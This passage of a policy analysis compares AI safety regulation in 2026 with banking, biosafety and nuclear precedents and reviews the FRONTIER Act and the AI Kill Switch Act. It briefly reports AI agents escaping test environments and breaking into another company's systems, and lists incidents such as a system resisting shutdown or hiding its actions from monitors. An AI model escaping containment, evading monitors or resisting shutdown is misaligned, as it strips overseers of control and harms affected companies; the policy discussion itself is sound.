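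The trade groups TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the exemption for smaller developers in California's SB 53. They cited DeepSeek and argued that the bill should target dangerous models whatever the developer's size, but lawmakers kept the exemption. The groups' point about safety was reasonable, though removing the exemption would also have put heavier duties on smaller competitors of the large technology companies among their members.

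These exemptions make SB 53 a poor barrier to newcomers, who avoid most of its duties until their revenue passes the threshold. The EU's label gives newcomers less protection because it has no revenue exemption. To show that a label was keeping newcomers out, critics would need evidence that companies had stopped just short of a threshold or abandoned a model because of the duties. Records and emails from the companies' investors might contain such evidence, but a count of new companies wouldn't be enough, since the price of chips also keeps many out.

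### Open-weight developers

The label could harm competition most by discouraging open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away may have little income from it to pay for testing or for the documentation the EU label requires. It also couldn't obey a rule that required it to cut off users.

Companies that sell access to closed models have a financial interest in such rules because they compete with models that anyone can download. Yann LeCun, then a computer scientist at Meta, accused companies such as Anthropic of using questionable studies of AI cyberattacks to frighten politicians into shutting out open models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that Anthropic had just described an attack that it said AI carried out with almost no human oversight. Evidence of AI-assisted attacks has since grown much stronger,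 which weakens LeCun's complaint about the studies but not the point about the companies' motive.

The dispute grew in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open models. Google and OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic didn't. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei admits that a ban would shield companies like his from competition but denies ever seeking one. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on companies that train models on the outputs of more advanced ones.

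Applying the same test to every model could still favour closed models. Suppose an open model and a closed one both give dangerous help with biology. The developer of the closed model could add a filter and release it the next day. Users could remove a filter from the open model, so its developer might have to withhold the model altogether. People who fear irreversible releases would say that the test had worked as intended, since the open model is harder to control. Critics would reply that researchers and small companies had lost a model they could study and modify freely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

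So far American policy has mostly spared open-weight developers. The federal framework for early testing reportedly exempts their models, and SB 53 doesn't forbid anyone to publish a model's parameters. The EU is a better place to look for harm to these developers. If developers released fewer open models above 10^25 FLOP in Europe than elsewhere after August 2025, and gave the duties attached to the label as the reason, that would be good evidence that the label was reducing competition. If releases fell everywhere, that would suggest another cause, such as higher training costs or a decision by developers to keep their best models for paying customers.

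## What banking, biosafety and nuclear regulation suggest, and the AI proposals of 2026

The closest precedent suggests that companies would rather lose an official danger label than keep it for publicity. After the financial crisis of 2008, the US government labelled four companies whose collapse might damage the whole economy. As with AI, the government imposed the burden because of harm the companies might do later. By October 2018 all four had shed the label, one of them by going to court.

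### How the United States labelled financial companies

In September 2008 the US government rescued AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover enormous losses on mortgage investments and couldn't pay. Its collapse could have caused several banks to fail, yet no regulator had effectively supervised the company as a whole. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which, like the EU's AI Act, has two routes to stricter rules, one automatic and one case by case. Banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets came under the rules automatically. A new committee of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, would decide which other financial companies to include.

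The council could designate a company if its financial distress, or its size and connections, could threaten the country's financial stability. It first screened for companies with at least $50 billion in assets and at least one other warning sign, such as $20 billion in debt. Staff then studied those companies in more detail. A company could ask for a hearing and received written reasons. Designation needed the votes of two-thirds of the council's ten voting members, including that of the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it.

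The council designated AIG and GE Capital, General Electric's lending business, in July 2013. It added two insurers, Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. The label, which became known as "systemically important", put each company under Federal Reserve supervision, with stricter rules on capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), ready cash and planning for bankruptcy. But the Federal Reserve hadn't finished its capital rules for insurers when the council labelled MetLife, so nobody could say how much the label would cost.

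### Why MetLife won in court

MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled its designation. She found that the council had departed from its own guidance without explanation and had ignored the cost of the label, but she did not find that MetLife was harmless.

In that 2012 guidance, the council had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed distress and looked only at the consequences. Collyer held that an agency may change its policy but must admit the change and explain it. The council had also said it would look for damage serious enough to hurt the wider economy, yet it never estimated how much MetLife's creditors and trading partners would lose.

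The point about cost came from *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a case on power plant pollution in which the Supreme Court held that an agency with a duty to regulate where "appropriate" must consider the cost. The Dodd-Frank Act let the council weigh any other risk-related factors it deemed appropriate, so Collyer applied the same reasoning. MetLife had argued that expensive rules could weaken the company and make distress more likely.

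The council had a reasonable answer on vulnerability. Few people in 2006 expected AIG to fail, so a council that had to show a company was likely to fail might act too late. AI regulators face the same difficulty, because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the case in January 2018, so no higher court settled the question. In 2019 the council adopted guidance that called for estimates of likelihood, costs and benefits before a designation, but it abandoned those requirements in 2023 under President Biden.

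### Ways out of a label

The council removed GE Capital's label in June 2016 because the company had cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing, though General Electric also had commercial reasons to leave lending. AIG, which had shrunk a great deal since the crisis, lost its label in September 2017. Prudential lost its label in October 2018 although it was no smaller than in 2013, which suggests that the change of administration mattered at least as much as any change in the company.

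The Dodd-Frank Act required the council to review every designation each year. No AI label now in force guarantees a developer an annual review, and none offers a way out like GE Capital's. In the EU, a developer mostly has to wait for competitors to overtake its model, because safeguards don't count in its favour. The nearest equivalent to selling a lending business would be building a model without the dangerous ability, for example by leaving research on pathogens out of the training data. Developers would have a reason to try this if officials removed the label once tests confirmed that the ability was absent.

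MetLife was able to win because the council had published its standards and explained its decision. A developer that disagreed with a designation by the National Security Agency (NSA) would have no published standards or explanation to show a judge. Officials could wrongly conclude from the case that publishing guidance only gives companies grounds to sue. Lawmakers can keep them from withholding guidance for that reason by requiring published criteria in the statute.

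Banks automatically face stricter rules once their assets pass a threshold. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, which relieved many regional banks of those rules. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and the government thought the danger to the financial system serious enough to protect all its depositors. Experts disagree about whether the old rules would have saved the bank, and the Federal Reserve could have applied some of them anyway. Still, a bank below the new threshold had turned out to be a threat to the system. A government that raises a compute threshold similarly risks exempting an AI model that turns out to be dangerous.

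The financial precedent is less helpful on which models to label, because "systemic" in finance refers to how one failure spreads to others, and AI regulators also need to watch for models that are dangerous on their own. Hacker and colleagues cite Kaufman and Scott, who define systemic risk as the risk of a breakdown in an entire system rather than in its individual parts. On that view, two unremarkable models could create a systemic risk if hundreds of banks used them for trading and both made the same mistake on the same day. This is part of their case against the EU's focus on single advanced models. But a model that could design a new weapon would be dangerous even if only one person used it, unlike AIG, which was dangerous because of what it owed to other companies.

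### Biosafety levels and nuclear hazard categories

The financial label had one level, and so does the EU's label for AI models. Laboratories that handle germs use four. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health publish a manual that matches each level to a set of precautions:

| Biosafety level | Typical germ | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
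| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Good basic practice and a sink for washing hands |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Limited access, and a safety cabinet for work that could create a spray |
| 3 | The bacterium that causes tuberculosis | Two sets of self-closing doors and air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, and a shower on the way out |

The level depends on the work as well as the germ. A hospital laboratory can test a blood sample for HIV at level 2, but a laboratory that grows the virus in large, concentrated amounts should use level 3. The manual is mostly advice, though federal funding conditions and the rules for the most dangerous germs make much of it binding in practice.

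The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far an accident could do serious harm. An accident at a category 1 facility could cause significant harm beyond the site, at a category 2 facility within the site, and at a category 3 facility only near the accident. For most facilities other than large reactors, staff divide the amount of each radioactive material by its published threshold and add the results. If a building holds 60 percent of the category 2 threshold for one material and 50 percent for another, the total is 1.1. This is more than 1, so the building belongs in category 2, even though it is below the threshold for each material alone. The operator must then write a safety analysis, which the department must approve and which must be more detailed for more dangerous facilities.

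The calculation assumes that safety equipment fails, so a building with excellent air filters stays in the same category as one with poor filters. The European Commission likewise gives developers little credit for safeguards. This makes sense in the nuclear system because the category determines how strong the operator's safeguards need to be. In the EU, every labelled model has the same duties under Article 55, so the label gives less guidance about how much protection is enough.

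### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nobody can measure a model's danger the way a technician can weigh plutonium, whose radiation per gram is known. Anthropic's trouble in grading its own models showed this, and officials applying a public scale would depend on the same imperfect tests.

Biologists sometimes have to act before they understand a danger. When a new coronavirus appeared in early 2020, the CDC advised laboratories to grow it only at biosafety level 3. Regulators could treat a new AI model the same way, with strict precautions at first and lighter ones once testers understood it better. Laboratories lose little when their staff wear extra protection for a few months, but an AI developer restricted for that long could lose much of a model's commercial life.

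A model's danger also changes with the time, tools and extra training that people give it. A partial solution, as with the two HIV laboratories, is to assign the level to a model and its setting together. A model could be at level 2 when it answers questions in a chat window and at level 3 when thousands of copies work unsupervised with internet access. Examiners would have to check how the developer was using the model, because its level could change overnight even if its parameters stayed the same.

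Biosafety and nuclear rules both rely on keeping a dangerous thing in one place, and the hardest problem in applying them to AI models is that models can be copied. Staff at a nuclear site can discover a theft by counting what is left, but copying a model's parameters leaves the original untouched. Biosafety is the closer comparison because germs can also multiply, though someone who steals a virus still needs a laboratory to grow it. A level that applied only to the developer's premises would have little effect on an open-weight model after release.

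The comparison with biosafety works best for unreleased models, which exist in a few guarded places where the developer can add walls, alarms and inspections. The break-ins of summer 2026 resembled laboratory leaks, since AI agents escaped the environments where developers were testing them. Rules for containment during testing could therefore borrow a good deal from biosafety, even if rules for release could not.

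### A hazard scale with resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned policy paper from November, proposes a scale of AI hazard levels explicitly based on the Energy Department's nuclear categories and the CDC's biosafety levels. Federal agencies would create the scale and specify the safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would work on them with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, and they would have six months to publish the result.

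This would address a weakness in Anthropic's own scale, on which two models at the same level can have different safeguards. A federal scale would also apply to every leading developer. But six months seems very short. The nuclear thresholds are based on decades of physics. The paper's plan to test the AI levels against real incidents would help more with hacking than with biological weapons, because there are hardly any incidents involving biological weapons.

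The paper also proposes placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether a model's safeguards matched its danger. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and banking regulators station examiners at the largest banks.

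After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks and too reluctant to speak up. AI examiners would face the same pressure to defer, and would also be tempted by the prospect of a much better-paid job at the company they were examining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. An AI agency could do the same, though each new inspector would need time to learn how the company works.

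For military AI, the paper proposes risk assessments and independent tests before use. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could be liable for harm if they hid dangers or recklessly ignored warnings. The liability proposal responds to legal protections for makers of ordinary weapons, which, according to the paper, could also shield AI companies.

The paper doesn't specify what examiners could do if a company's safeguards were too weak, or how a company could contest its level. MetLife's case shows how much can depend on those details. A company might ignore an examiner who could only write reports, but if examiners could stop a release immediately, one official's mistake could cost the company a fortune.

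### The FRONTIER Act

Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a more detailed proposal on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model they deploy and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
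- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They must publish a safety framework, register with the department and hire an independent auditor every year.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. They must also hire an independent verification organisation that the department has licensed.

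Unlike biosafety levels, these tiers depend on money. A laboratory that had spent $6 billion on a very dangerous model but had no customers would stay in the lowest tier. It would still have to report incidents, which California could not effectively require because its fines don't apply to developers with so little revenue.

The bill directs officials to set the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at levels that include developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, but the department could only raise the thresholds, not lower them. If better algorithms made a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, officials couldn't lower the compute threshold to include its developer.

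The bill's incident-reporting rules go further than California's. Developers would have to report any loss of control and any theft of a model's parameters, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's but also covers help with cyber weapons.

### Who would verify the largest developers

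A verification organisation would assess whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $30 billion in benefits a year and has a 5 percent annual chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected annual loss is $5 billion, so the model would seem to pass. An extra safeguard that cost $50 million and halved the chance of disaster would reduce the expected loss by $2.5 billion, fifty times its cost. But the definition doesn't clearly require that safeguard, because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk.

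The standard therefore lets a more useful model be more dangerous. It also lets a developer's customers get the benefits while other people bear the risk. A better test would compare the cost of each practical safeguard with the harm it prevents, as the break-even calculation for labels does. That would also address the complaint about costs that helped MetLife win.

To keep verifiers honest, the bill would require them to show that they were independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, but could keep it if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, would report on the verifiers' independence every year.

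The market would be unusually small, with perhaps five developers in the top tier. A verifier with two clients could lose half its income by offending one. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. This protection may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it removes one reason to be thorough. Ball's plan for private certification would instead protect the developers.

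Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes a different order in its August blueprint. The government would first set binding standards and have its own examiners check compliance. Accredited private verifiers would help only once their market was strong enough to resist capture, which may take years because the top tier has so few clients. Government examiners would avoid the commercial conflict, but Congress would have to pay for a large technical staff that doesn't yet exist.

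### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Internal use matters because a developer's most capable models may be unreleased. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The reporting duty covers only the largest developers, although the Secretary's power covers every frontier developer.

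The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. Suppose the Secretary issues an order on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing the same day. The department must decide by 31 March, and the order lapses on 7 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. If the developer doesn't ask for a hearing, the provisional order could last up to 45 days.

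A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order must list the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

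The department would run the administrative hearing itself, though it would have to show the developer its evidence and prove that the evidence was adequate. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until a final one existed, so if the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer might never get before a judge. A Secretary could therefore impose a delay longer than the export restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted less than three weeks, without having to defend it in court.

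If the Secretary has published methods for judging this kind of danger, the bill also requires the department to apply them and include a technical assessment with its written finding. Otherwise, the bill doesn't require an assessment. This could discourage a Secretary who remembers MetLife's victory from publishing any methods. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish its methods, perhaps with a classified annex.

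The emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report on how the government had used the power. These rules would have protected Anthropic much better in June, but only if they had applied. The Commerce Department justified its restriction by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. In future, it could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk and keep using export law.

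### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

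The FRONTIER Act doesn't explicitly require a developer to be able to obey an emergency order. The Kill Switch Act would require this, and officials would check that the developer had complied. The requirement revives one of the more disputed parts of California's vetoed SB 1047. Supporters such as Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compare it to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster. Being able to stop a model that runs on the developer's own computers seems a modest requirement, and most developers presumably meet it already. The requirement would do nothing about copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

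The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at current prices, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. As computing gets cheaper, a developer can do more training before reaching the threshold. This keeps the number of covered systems small without new legislation, though older models would also stop being covered as the cost of training them fell.

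The government could issue an order only after a "covered incident", such as a system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or doing $100 million in damage. The death and damage figures are far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which is the same as California's, but the government would have to wait for something to go wrong.

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the restriction on Anthropic's models, but it might not have applied to either. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. A judge might decide that the agents had left the test when they broke into another company's systems, but the bill should settle this. In Anthropic's case, the government hadn't shown that a covered incident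 had occurred.

A developer could appeal within 48 hours, but the appeal would go to the same Secretary, who would have five days to decide. The order would remain in force during the appeal, and the bill does not limit how long an order can last. The two bills also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency power exclusive unless another law expressly referred to it. Adding such a reference to the Kill Switch Act could resolve the conflict.

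### How the proposals compare

| | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial label of 2010 | A council of regulators, by a two-thirds vote | Company data, with written reasons | Until the council removes it, with a review each year | A hearing, then a federal court |
| November 2026 hazard scale | Federal agencies, with examiners inside companies | Tests and inspections | Not specified | Not specified |
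| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Commerce Secretary | A preliminary judgement, then a written finding | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | A hearing in the department, then a federal court after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act order | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident | No fixed limit | To the same Secretary |

The financial council offered the best protection against a hasty or partisan decision, but it spent well over a year on MetLife, and a process that slow would be useless against a model that was attacking hospitals. Both bills sensibly let one official act first, but neither requires anyone else's agreement to keep the order in place. In the FRONTIER Act, that official holds the same post as the one who restricted Anthropic's models in June. Congress could let the Secretary impose the first order alone and require a vote by several agencies, or a judge's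 approval, to extend it beyond two or three weeks.

The hazard scale and the emergency powers would also work better together. A published scale would give a Secretary a standard for judging a model, and the developer could cite that standard when contesting a decision. The scale would need to be backed by a power of this kind, because resident examiners can't protect anyone if a company is free to ignore them.

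### Where the bills stand

*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. After the Hugging Face attack, he also wanted to add language on containing models. The following month, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said the chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November election might be remote.

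Senators were also debating whether to give developers a "duty of care" and let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would put more of the burden on developers without requiring the government to identify an imminent disaster. Like other broad standards, its effect would depend largely on who decided what was reasonable.

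Whether to limit the states' powers is a major obstacle to agreement. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Developers would gain a single set of rules, but states could no longer fill gaps in those areas if the federal rules proved weak. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set the safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would only partly do this, because officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks but developers would still identify their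 own risk thresholds.

Neither House bill appears to have become law as of early December 2026. Both will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though sponsors can reintroduce them. Until Congress acts, the Commerce Department can still try to restrict a model under the export powers it used in June, and the developer would have none of the deadlines or hearings in these bills.
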